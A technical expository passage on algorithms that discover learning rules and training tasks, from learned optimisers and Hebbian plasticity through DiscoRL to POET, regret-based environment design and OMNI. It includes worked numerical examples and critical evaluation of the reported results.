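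One agent edits the optimiser's code. A second agent edits the first agent's instructions and may also edit its own. After each round, the system trains and tests the new optimiser, adds it to a tree of earlier versions, and picks a version from the tree as the next starting point. The average score on 16 test functions, where 1 means finding the lowest value every time, rose from 0.883 for a simple starting design to 0.967 over 100 rounds. The best earlier method scored 0.894. The largest jump came in round 63, when the agents combined several search methods and gave the steering network information about its progress.

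These figures somewhat overstate the optimiser's performance, because the system tested each version on the test functions during the search and could favour designs that happened to suit them. Yu and colleagues found that the final optimiser also beat learned rivals on altered functions and on planning flight paths for drones. But the functions mostly had 20 to 30 variables, and the researchers have not tried the approach on rules for training large networks.

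### Connections that change with use

All these optimisers act on a network from outside and stop once training ends, whereas the connections in a brain keep changing. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger.

Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, gave each connection a fixed part and a part that changes with experience. Its strength at any moment is

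$$w + a\,H$$

and after each step the trace $H$ changes according to

$$H \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,H + \eta\, x_{\text{in}}\, x_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, so $H$ is a running average of their product. The inner loop changes only $H$, which starts at zero in every lifetime. The outer loop uses gradient descent to find $w$, $a$ and $\eta$. It can make a connection fixed by setting $a$ to zero, or adjust how strongly the connection reacts to experience.

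Take a connection with $w = 0.1$, $a = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$. Its sending neuron is active for two steps and then falls silent:

| Step | Sending neuron | Receiving neuron | $H$ afterwards | Strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.8 |

After two steps, the sending neuron has fifteen times its initial influence. In the third step, the connection begins to weaken. If the outer loop had set $a = -2$, the same experience would have changed the strength to −0.7, −1.3 and then −0.6, so the sending neuron would have come to suppress the receiving one.

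Miconi and colleagues tested this on memory. They showed a network five random patterns of 1,000 black or white dots, then gave it one of them with half the dots missing. After about 200 lifetimes of outer-loop training, the network filled in the missing half of new patterns with less than 1% of all dots wrong. They couldn't get an ordinary recurrent network to do this. On a much easier version, with two patterns of 50 dots, the best fixed-weight network they found needed about 500,000 lifetimes and 2,050 neurons, while a plastic network needed 2,000 lifetimes and 51 neurons.

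This comparison favours plasticity, because people had known since 1982 that networks with hand-written Hebbian rules are good at completing patterns. Plastic networks also did better than ordinary ones at exploring a maze, and about as well as other meta-learning methods at recognising new handwritten characters from a few examples. In each case people chose the wiring, the tasks and the general form of the rule.

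### Neuromodulation and ANML

A rule of this kind changes the connections all the time, whether or not there is anything worth learning. In brains, chemicals such as dopamine can turn learning up or down. *Backpropamine* (2020) added an artificial version, in which the network itself produces a signal that controls how much the traces change at each moment. In the example above, a signal of zero in the second step would have stopped the connection from learning anything from that step.

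Neuromodulation can also protect old knowledge. When an ordinary network learns one task after another, gradient descent overwrites the weights that earlier tasks relied on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, including Clune, 2020) describes ANML, a method that uses an outer loop to search for a solution. In ANML, one network learns to classify pictures. A second network receives the same picture and multiplies each of the first network's internal signals by a number. If that number is near zero, the signal hardly affects the answer, and gradient descent hardly changes the connections that carry it. The second network therefore controls which parts of the first can learn from each picture.

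The outer loop trained this gate by differentiating through whole sequences of tasks. ANML then learned 600 classes in sequence, with more than 9,000 updates (about 15 per class), without catastrophic forgetting. No earlier method had done as well on so long a sequence. ANML learned where to make changes, but still made them by gradient descent. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) extended the method to BERT and added occasional replay of old examples.

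### Random networks that learn to walk

Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi went further and learned no starting weights at all. In *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020), every lifetime begins with new random weights, and each connection then follows its own rule:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(A\,x_{\text{in}}x_{\text{out}} + B\,x_{\text{in}} + C\,x_{\text{out}} + D)$$

An evolution strategy found the five numbers for each connection. Within about 100 time steps, the random network of a simulated four-legged robot organised itself into a controller that could walk. Only the outer loop used the reward, so the network received none during its lifetime. The robot could also walk with a kind of leg damage absent during evolution, which it could not do when controlled by a network with evolved fixed weights.

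This is a clear case of an outer loop learning a rule instead of a skill, and the rule proved more robust. The genome was not compact, though, because evolution had to find five numbers for each connection instead of a single weight.

### Plasticity in 2025 and 2026

*Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) added Hebbian connections and a learned neuromodulation signal to the Transformer, but the strongest recent results come from much smaller networks.

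Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, studied problems where a learner has to draw a conclusion it was never taught. In one of them, eight items have a hidden order, and each item is a random list of 100 numbers. The network practises only on neighbouring pairs, choosing which item is higher and then receiving feedback on whether it was right. The researchers then freeze its connections and test it on pairs it has never compared, such as the second item and the fifth.

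A control network takes in the main network's internal activity and the feedback, and puts out a single number $m$. That number scales a Hebbian change to the plastic connections $P$ between two layers with activities $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$P \leftarrow \lambda P + \eta\, m\, h_2 h_1^{\top}$$

Every lifetime uses new items, so the outer loop cannot store the answers. It has to find a network in which learning about neighbouring items also puts the others in order. AutoHebb was better than rival learning methods at ordering items, sorting them into groups and learning several such tasks in turn. It also handled larger problems than it was trained on. Removing the control signal, the Hebbian rule or the outer loop made performance worse.

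The outer loop had in effect built in the assumption that items have an order. Levine and colleagues present this as a strength, because animals seem to make such assumptions too, but it means the rule suits problems with the kind of structure the researchers chose. All the tasks required only a choice between two answers.

### Why long runs are so difficult

To improve a learning rule by gradient descent, the outer loop has to work out how a small change to the rule affects the loss at the end of training. The effect passes through every step in between. In MAML, the slope of the later loss contained one factor of $1 - aL''(w)$, because the inner loop took one step. With $N$ steps there are $N$ such factors, multiplied together:

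$$\prod_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - aL''(w_k)\bigr)$$

If each factor is 1.1, the product after 1,000 steps is about $2 \times 10^{41}$, and if each is 0.9, it is about $2 \times 10^{-46}$. The meta-gradient is then either too large or too small to be useful. The same problem occurs in real training, where there are millions of weights and the factors are matrices, and in plastic networks when the outer loop differentiates through a long lifetime.

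Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided the worst of this by cutting each run into pieces of 20 steps, which tends to favour rules that work well in the short term. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies, which need only the final loss of each run and no chain of derivatives, but they had to complete a full run for every score. That is a large part of why VeLO took so much compute to train. Celo2 compromises by updating the optimiser after every 50 steps and keeping a record of the earlier random changes, so that the gradient estimate is still correct on average for a slightly smoothed version of the loss.

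Learned optimisers also tend to break down on runs longer than those they trained on. Huang and colleagues argue that small errors add up until training diverges, and that the usual way of training optimisers makes this worse. Each practice run starts from random weights, so most of the computation goes into early steps that the optimiser already handles well. The team therefore saved the network at its best point in a run and resumed from there 80% of the time. Training the optimiser this way was unstable at first, because an untrained optimiser can't handle late steps. The method worked once they had the optimiser start by imitating a hand-written one, AdamW or Muon, and gradually take over.

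Plastic networks can also become unstable because a stronger connection makes the receiving neuron more active, which increases the product of the two activities and strengthens the connection again. People have designed several safeguards against this runaway growth. The factor $1-\eta$ in the rule of Miconi and colleagues stops the growth but also erases memories. They also tested Oja's rule, an older formula that limits growth without forgetting while the neurons are silent. The 2025 Transformer work caps the total size of each change.

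Hand-written rules also remain competitive. In tests by Choi and colleagues, tuned momentum averaged 76.2% on nine graph tasks, against 76.4% for the learned optimiser, and tuned AdamW beat the learned optimiser by more than two points on a vision Transformer. However, tuning AdamW for that one task took 8.6 times as much GPU time as training the learned optimiser. That difference hardly matters to a company about to spend months on a single training run, because tuning on small models takes only a few hours and a failure late in the run would be very expensive. Muon's win at 1.3 billion weights suggests that hand-written rules are still the safer choice for such runs.

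Plasticity rules compete with a different method, in-context learning, which already lets large language models learn new tasks without changing their weights. According to *NeuroPlastic* (2026), researchers have tested neuromodulated plasticity mainly on small recurrent networks. Such plasticity should be most useful where a model has to remember what it has learned after the input is gone, but checking this would require tests at the scale of a leading language model.

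## DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule found by machine

Learned optimisers such as VeLO start from the gradient of a loss that somebody has already written. In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the agent which action was right, so the learning rule first has to specify what the agent should predict and how those predictions and the rewards should change its policy, the probability it gives to each action in each situation.

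The standard hand-designed answer is a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the total future reward from situation $s$, counting later rewards for less. Suppose an agent predicts 5, acts, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a situation where it predicts 6. If each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by a factor of 0.9, its new estimate for the first situation is

$$1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$$

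The rule moves the old prediction from 5 towards 6.4. It also makes the action more likely, because the result was 1.4 better than expected. Using a later prediction to correct an earlier one is called bootstrapping.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried to learn both halves of the rule, a goal they compare to Clune's second pillar. In their method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs its policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers to which nobody has given a meaning. The rule is a recurrent network that reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, from the latest step to the earliest. At each step it receives the reward, the discount factor (0.9 above), the probability of the action taken, the vectors for the current and next situations, and a signal for whether the game ended. It outputs a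 number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ change in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \hat\pi\,\nabla \log p \;-\; c\,\nabla K(y, \hat y)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the action taken. The first term makes that action more likely when $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The second term moves $y$ towards its target, where $K$ measures how far apart the two are and $c$ sets the term's weight. The rule never receives the screen image or which action was taken, so it can train agents in games with quite different screens and controls.

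At first $y$ has no effect on behaviour. The outer loop has to find a meaning and a use for it at the same time, which made training unstable until the researchers added several stabilising terms. They trained the rule on 15 toy environments (grid worlds, and chains of choices in which the first action determines a reward at the end), with 960 agents learning in parallel for about $10^{10}$ steps.

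The vector $y$ came to hold much the same information as a value function. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as from a hand-designed value function. It could also recover values for shorter horizons, which the hand-designed function captured poorly. On the training tasks, a version of LPG that was given a value function did much worse than the version that learned what to predict.

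Although LPG had been learned only on toy tasks, it trained agents that beat human scores on 14 Atari games. Overall, it performed worse on Atari than A2C, a standard hand-written rule, but its results there improved quickly as the number of toy environments grew.

### How DiscoRL works

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), whose paper appeared in *Nature*, replaced the toy tasks with full-scale games at Google DeepMind. Agents in their system, DiscoRL, make two kinds of prediction without a set meaning: $y$ for a situation, and $z$ for an action in a situation. They also predict two quantities that people defined, one of which is the value of each action. In this respect DiscoRL relies on human ideas more than LPG did. Discovery repeats the following steps:

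1. A population of agents plays, each in its own environment.
2. A meta-network, which all the agents share, reads each agent's recent outputs and rewards backwards and produces targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$.
3. Each agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. After a number of these updates, the system estimates how well the agents now play and changes the meta-network's weights so that its targets would have made them play better.

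The loss in step 3 adds up the distances $D$ between the three outputs and their targets, with a further term for the two predictions that people defined:

$$L = L_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{x\,\in\,\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D(x, \hat x)$$

The meta-network begins with random weights, so its first targets are useless. When discovery ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents. An agent in a new game therefore learns by the discovered rule but starts without any skill from the earlier games.

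Step 4 uses a meta-gradient. If $\eta$ stands for the meta-network's weights and $J$ for the agents' performance, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

The first factor is the effect of the rule on the agent's weights, and the second is the effect of those weights on performance. Take a rule with a single number $\eta$ and an agent with a single weight $\theta$. At each update the rule sets the target $2\eta$, and the agent moves a tenth of the way there:

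$$\theta \leftarrow 0.9\,\theta + 0.2\,\eta$$

A small increase in $\eta$ raises $\theta$ by 0.2 times that increase after one update. The multiplier is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.38$ after two updates and 0.542 after three. If performance rises by 3 for each unit of $\theta$, the meta-gradient after three updates is about 1.6, so the outer loop increases $\eta$.

Over a long run, the effect of $\eta$ on $\theta$ would approach 2, so an outer loop that covers three updates captures only about a quarter of it. LPG and DiscoRL both have some error of this kind, because tracing the effect through an agent's whole lifetime would take too much memory. DiscoRL also saves memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all.

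Meta-gradients partly address the objection that an outer loop gets too little information to design a learning algorithm. An evolutionary search gets one score from each lifetime, whereas a meta-gradient indicates how to adjust every weight in the rule, many times per lifetime. People still have to write a reinforcement learning method to estimate $\nabla_\theta J$, but the learned rule can outperform the method that trained it, as LPG did on most of its toy tasks.

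### Results on games

Oh and colleagues discovered a first rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. It reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper. Each game's score is scaled so that random play gets 0 and a reference human gets 1, and the interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results so that extreme games have less effect. In a typical game, the agents beat random play by nearly fourteen times as much as the human did. Disco57 scored higher than any published hand-designed rule, including MuZero and Dreamer, which learn a model of the game as well as how to play it, and it took less computing time than MuZero.

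The evidence of transfer comes from the other benchmarks rather than the Atari score, because the rule came from the same 57 Atari games. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. Its score on the dungeon game NetHack would have placed third in a 2021 competition, and it reached that score without the hand-made subtasks people often add for the game.

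The discovery process produced a second rule, Disco103, from Atari, ProcGen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It also reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero's performance on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, neither of which the discovery process had used. According to Oh and colleagues, the rules improved with more experience and with more numerous, varied and difficult environments.

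Finding the best Atari rule took about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to roughly three ordinary experiments on each. Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048. At two cores per chip, the Disco103 run used about 84 TPU-months, compared with roughly 4,000 for VeLO. Even at full speed, its chips could have performed only about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in that time, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

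This is probably the strongest result so far for the second pillar, since a learned rule beat the best hand-made ones on a benchmark that researchers had worked on for a decade. People still handled the other two pillars by choosing the 103 environments and the agents' networks, and they also chose the general form of the update and the outer loop. The evidence comes mostly from games with a fixed list of possible actions, so it is limited evidence of how well the rule would work for robots, which have to choose continuous quantities such as forces.

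### What the predictions track

The unlabelled predictions in Disco57 differ from a value function. They often spike shortly before an important event, such as a large reward. They also carry information about how random the agent's policy will soon be, and they depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value prediction do. When the researchers disturbed the predictions for later steps, the targets for the current step changed substantially, so the discovery process had produced a form of bootstrapping. Nobody has yet worked out exactly what each prediction means.

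Disco103 also has a memory that lasts from one update to the next. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested what this memory does in Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball. Agents learned to play well even when the rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than normal. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the agents no longer coped with rewards smaller than normal. The memory therefore seems to help the rule adjust to the size of the rewards, which people usually handle with a separate formula.

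### Disco103 outside its original setting

Google DeepMind released Disco103, so other researchers have been able to test it. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared it with DQN, the rule with which DeepMind first reached human level on many Atari games in 2015. The agents were small networks that learned for 4 million steps, and in the Atari games they received the contents of the console's memory instead of the picture. The average scores of five agents were:

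| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

A rule from 2015 won four of the six games, including two that were used to discover Disco103. This does not contradict the *Nature* results, which came from much larger agents and, on Atari, 200 million steps. But it suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on conditions like those in which it was discovered, and that the rule is not yet a general replacement for hand-written ones.

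Luo also found that Disco103 recovered faster than DQN when the controls in Catch were suddenly reversed. But the two agents kept different amounts of old experience to learn from, and once Luo made the amounts equal, DQN recovered slightly faster.

Disco103 did better when a partner was learning at the same time, a setting its discovery had not included. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared it with MAPPO, a hand-written method for teams, in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, because they had settled into fixed habits and kept colliding with partners who did not share them. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The two systems also differed in their networks and in how they stored experience, so the learning rule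 may not explain the whole gap.

### When a neural rule is the right choice

A rule like Disco103 is a network that nobody can read, and finding it takes a great deal of experience. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Alexander Goldie and colleagues compared this approach with training a second network to imitate the learned rule (distillation), fitting a readable formula to the rule, and asking a language model to propose rules as code. They tested the methods on several learned components of reinforcement learning, including LPG.

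The best method depended mainly on how many inputs the component had. For the part of PPO that stops the policy from changing too much at once, which has few inputs, the language model's proposals did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. For an optimiser with about a dozen inputs, both the language model and the readable formulas failed badly, while the neural network learned well.

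Goldie and colleagues could not try those two alternatives on LPG, because a formula would have needed more than 380 variables to cover 20 steps of experience, and the language model had no known algorithm to start from. Distilling LPG into a smaller network improved its average results on new games and needed no further play.

A neural rule is therefore the better choice when the rule has to combine many signals and no good formula exists to start from, as in DiscoRL. If a decent algorithm exists and its inputs are easy to understand, a language model produces a readable rule from far fewer trials. The experiments trained each rule only once. They also used o3-mini, a language model from early 2025, so language models are probably the better choice in more cases now.

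### Rules written as code by language models

Two projects in 2026 used newer language models to evolve whole rules. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) banned bootstrapping and the other standard ways of learning values to see whether unfamiliar rules would emerge. They trained 25 agents with each candidate rule, five in each of five environments. One search took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

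The better of the two winning rules learns a model of the environment, plans a few steps ahead in it, and trains the policy to imitate the plans. On a swimming task that the search had not used, it scored 248, compared with 95 for PPO, the best hand-written rule there. On a walking task it scored only 1,604, while the hand-written rule SAC scored 4,595. These are the best scores at any point in training, and the evolved rules' scores often fell afterwards. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules recombine known mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new kind of update.

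*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from working versions of SAC, PPO and DQN and let a language model rewrite up to five parts of each. The evolved programs beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. But much of this came from weak starting code. When the search began from stronger public versions of SAC, it still improved scores on all nine tasks, but the median gain was 2.6%. That is a small gain to measure with three training runs per program, especially as the researchers seem to have chosen each winner by the same scores they report.

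The most common discovery, found in 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, was to replace the squared error with a loss that is less sensitive to extreme errors. People have used such losses for decades. The programs carried over to new tasks fairly well. Li and colleagues tested four of them on eight other tasks each. Three improved results on six or seven tasks, but the fourth did so on only two, because it contained step counts that suited its original task.

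### Generated games for discovering rules

If better rules need more environments, human designers will eventually be unable to supply enough of them. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) began to address this problem for LPG by having a program choose grid worlds based on how far the learned rule fell short of a reference algorithm.

GREMLIN replaces human-made games with games built from random neural networks. In each game, one network computes how the state changes after each action, and two others compute the reward. Gaspard kept only games in which an agent could learn to beat simple fixed patterns of actions, and ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on 16 of them for about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule trained better agents than an untrained meta-network did on all 26 games he tried, including the six in the table above.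 On LunarLander, for example, the average score was 47 with the discovered rule and −185 with the untrained meta-network.

What a rule learns from random games can therefore carry over to games people made. The rule still did worse than DQN on all six human-made games and worse than Disco103 on five. Gaspard cannot tell whether this was because the generated games were too similar or because the training was too short, as Disco57's discovery used about 150 times as many steps. Every generated game had four actions, lasted exactly 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, so a rule trained on them had little exposure to delayed rewards.

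## POET and algorithms that invent their own training tasks

DiscoRL's best rule came from 103 environments, all made or chosen by people. In Clune's third pillar, an algorithm makes the environments too. He considered this the hardest of the three pillars, partly because the two obvious methods are too limited.

One way to generate training tasks is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. The opponent improves as fast as the agent does, so there is always something left to learn, and this worked very well for Go and the video game Dota. But the board, the rules and the goal never change, and Clune argues that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science. The other way is to pick environments that raise a score for general intelligence. This fails because the score gives no signal or a misleading one, as IQ tests would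 if they were used to breed intelligent bacteria. Clune allows that aiming environments at a chosen target can still work if the learner is already fairly close to it.

In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley built a forerunner of open-ended search, a system that evolved mazes alongside networks that solved them. The mazes became more complex, but nothing pushed a network to get better at a maze it had already solved. The system also discarded any maze that no current network could solve immediately, even if one of them could have learned it with practice.

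### How POET works

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) dealt with both problems. Its algorithm keeps a list of pairs, each with an obstacle course and a simulated two-legged walker controlled by a small neural network. A few numbers define each course: the ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

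A run starts with one flat course and one random walker, and then repeats four operations:

1. Every so often, take the courses whose walkers score at least 200 and make up to 512 slightly altered copies, for example with higher stumps.
2. Test existing walkers on the new courses. Keep a course only if the score lies between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are hopeless or already mastered, and give priority to those least like earlier courses.
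3. Improve every walker on its own course, using an evolution strategy.
4. At regular intervals, try each walker on the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. If it beats the walker that belongs to a course, a copy of it takes over.

When the list is full, at 20 pairs in the main experiments, the oldest course drops out.

The last operation, transfer, mattered most. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along without standing up fully, which works well enough on flat ground. At iteration 400, that course produced a child course with small stumps. A copy of the crouching walker kept tripping over them at first, but after several hundred more iterations it had learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright walker transferred back to the flat course and reached 349 points after further training. The original walker, with the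 same amount of training, got stuck at 309.

Across three runs, POET attempted roughly 19,000 transfers per run, and about half replaced a walker with a better one. Without transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class, which combine high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and ran the same evolution strategy on each one from scratch. They made five attempts per course, with up to 16,000 steps each. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to count a course as solved. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

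A hand-made curriculum is a stronger baseline. The one compared with POET started on flat ground and made the obstacles a little harder each time the walker scored 200, until it reached the target course. It used as much computation as POET had spent on the target course and all its ancestors. Walkers trained this way often solved courses in the easiest of three classes but fell well short on the other two.

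The comparison favours POET because the researchers picked the targets from courses it had already solved. POET might never have solved a course picked in advance, and the researchers say it can't guarantee reaching a chosen target. Still, the tests show that an ordinary optimiser can solve these courses if it trains on the right ones first, and that neither brute force nor the most natural sequence of courses is enough.

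Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores to train controllers with only about 2,800 weights. POET generated the environments, but people designed the network, the training method, the simulator and the list of obstacles. The walkers are also specialists. Each trains on one fixed course at a time, and skills carry over only when a transfer succeeds.

### Enhanced POET

POET eventually runs out of new courses because it has so few types of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers describing each course with a small network that computes the ground's height at each horizontal position. HyperNEAT uses the same kind of network as its genome. NEAT evolves the network, so the courses begin as flats and slopes and become more intricate as the network grows.

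This made it harder to tell whether a course was new, because there were no longer any stump heights to compare. The solution was to compare how courses rank the walkers. Suppose three walkers score 280, 200 and 120 on one course and 250, 180 and 100 on another. The order is the same, so the second course adds nothing. On a third course they score 60, 150 and 240. The program converts ranks into numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first course becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5) and the third becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between them is

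$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

and the third course probably calls for a different skill. The calculation never refers to obstacles, so it could work in almost any kind of environment. On the original courses it took 82% more computation than the hand-made measure to produce the same variety. A stricter test for transfers saved about 20%.

To tell whether a run was still making progress, the researchers counted the courses that the system eventually solved and that had been neither too easy nor too hard when judged against all the walkers so far. For the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. For the enhanced version, it was still rising at 60,000, although a little more slowly in the second half because harder courses took longer to solve. A run of that length took 12 days on 750 cores.

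Wang and colleagues also repeated the earlier tests, adding the reinforcement learning method PPO and a smoother curriculum that raised the whole landscape from flat to full height in 50 steps. Both direct training and the curriculum did significantly worse than POET on courses from the middle and end of its runs. Wang and colleagues still expect the count to level off eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many landscapes.

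### What to reward the generator for

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points make sense only for this walker and this scoring system. A general environment generator needs a general reward, and Clune called the choice of one a wide open question. He suggested rewarding a new environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than agents starting from scratch, and if it is neither trivial nor impossible for them. The first condition favours environments with shared structure, such as similar laws of physics. He thought it likely that none of his ideas would simply work.

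Trivial variations are the main problem. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is learnable, and practice on one helps with the next, so an endless supply of them would satisfy both of Clune's conditions. Checking the first condition also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training fresh agents for comparison.

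### Regret

A different answer is to reward the generator for the learner's regret, which is the best achievable score minus the learner's score. Take four mazes in which reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, and more for getting there quickly:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Short maze | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Long maze | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
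| Goal walled in | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A generator rewarded only when the learner fails would score a maze with a walled-in goal as highly as a long, solvable maze. A generator that maximises regret would first choose a short maze, the easiest one that the learner can't yet solve reliably. Once the learner has mastered the short maze, the long one has the highest regret.

Nobody knows the best achievable score in advance, so Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a second agent and used its score instead. In their system, PAIRED, a third network, the generator, places the walls, start and goal of each maze and is rewarded by how much the second agent outscores the learner. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and the second agent jointly respond as well as possible to the learner,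 then the learner's largest regret over all mazes, meaning its largest shortfall from the best achievable score, is as small as it can be.

PAIRED's agents then tried human-designed mazes with no further training. They solved one, Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Agents trained by a generator that only minimised their score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on randomly placed walls solved neither.

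Training a network to design mazes is difficult, though, so *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) went back to mutation. Its method, ACCEL, starts with simple levels such as an empty room, makes small random edits, and keeps the edited levels with high estimated regret. It trains one agent on all of them. In mazes far larger than any in training, this agent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for the next-best method, which chose among random levels without editing them.

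ACCEL also produced walking courses in POET's hardest class, using less than 0.5% of the simulated experience that POET needed. Its single agent succeeded 12% of the time on new courses from that class, compared with 2% for the best rival. Although 12% is low, the task is harder than POET's, where each walker has to master only its own course. ACCEL's agents rarely succeeded on six courses modelled on ones that POET had solved.

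Regret can stay high on levels where the agent can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze that has its goal at the left or right end and no clue as to which. The agent earns 1 point at the correct end and loses 1 at the other, so guessing averages 0, while an agent that knew the goal's location would score 1. The regret is therefore 1, and practice can't reduce it. If ordinary mazes can never have a regret above 0.9, the generator eventually chooses only T-mazes and the agent stops learning. The paper's remedy is to fix the agent's behaviour in the T-mazes, then minimise regret over the remaining levels, and repeat. This works in small experiments, but repeating it until every level is covered is infeasible in practice.

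The estimates of regret are a more immediate problem. ACCEL relies on how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the usual estimates follow the agent's success rate more than its regret, so agents spend much of their time on levels they have already mastered. Their alternative is much simpler. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the score is

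$$p\,(1-p)$$

which is 0.25 for a level it solves half the time, 0.09 at 90%, and zero for a level it always or never solves. Choosing levels by this score beat ACCEL and other methods in four sets of navigation and grid-world tasks. Regret itself worked well in cases simple enough to calculate it exactly, so the fault lay with the estimates.

By 2025 this score, called learnability, had become a prevailing alternative to regret, according to *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025). *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret but tries to approximate it better. In 2026, Gaspard's filter for random games in GREMLIN served a similar purpose. But learnability still fails on the T-maze, because an agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible score. Learnability also requires a clear definition of success and, like regret, doesn't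 distinguish worthwhile tasks from ones like the silverware example.

### Letting a language model judge what is interesting

People can usually tell that the hundredth arrangement of silverware is not worth learning, but researchers have struggled to express that judgement as a formula. An agent rewarded for novelty, for example, may produce endless superficial variations. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to make the judgement instead, because its training text includes a great deal about what people find interesting and boring.

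OMNI first measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on each task has recently changed. It then gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI makes the agent about a thousand times less likely to practise it. The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 impossible ones. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

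| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 82 | 14 |

The language model did almost as well as a judge that knew the right answers. However, the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and most people could have spotted the pattern from the names alone. They got similar results when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones, but those are fairly easy to spot too.

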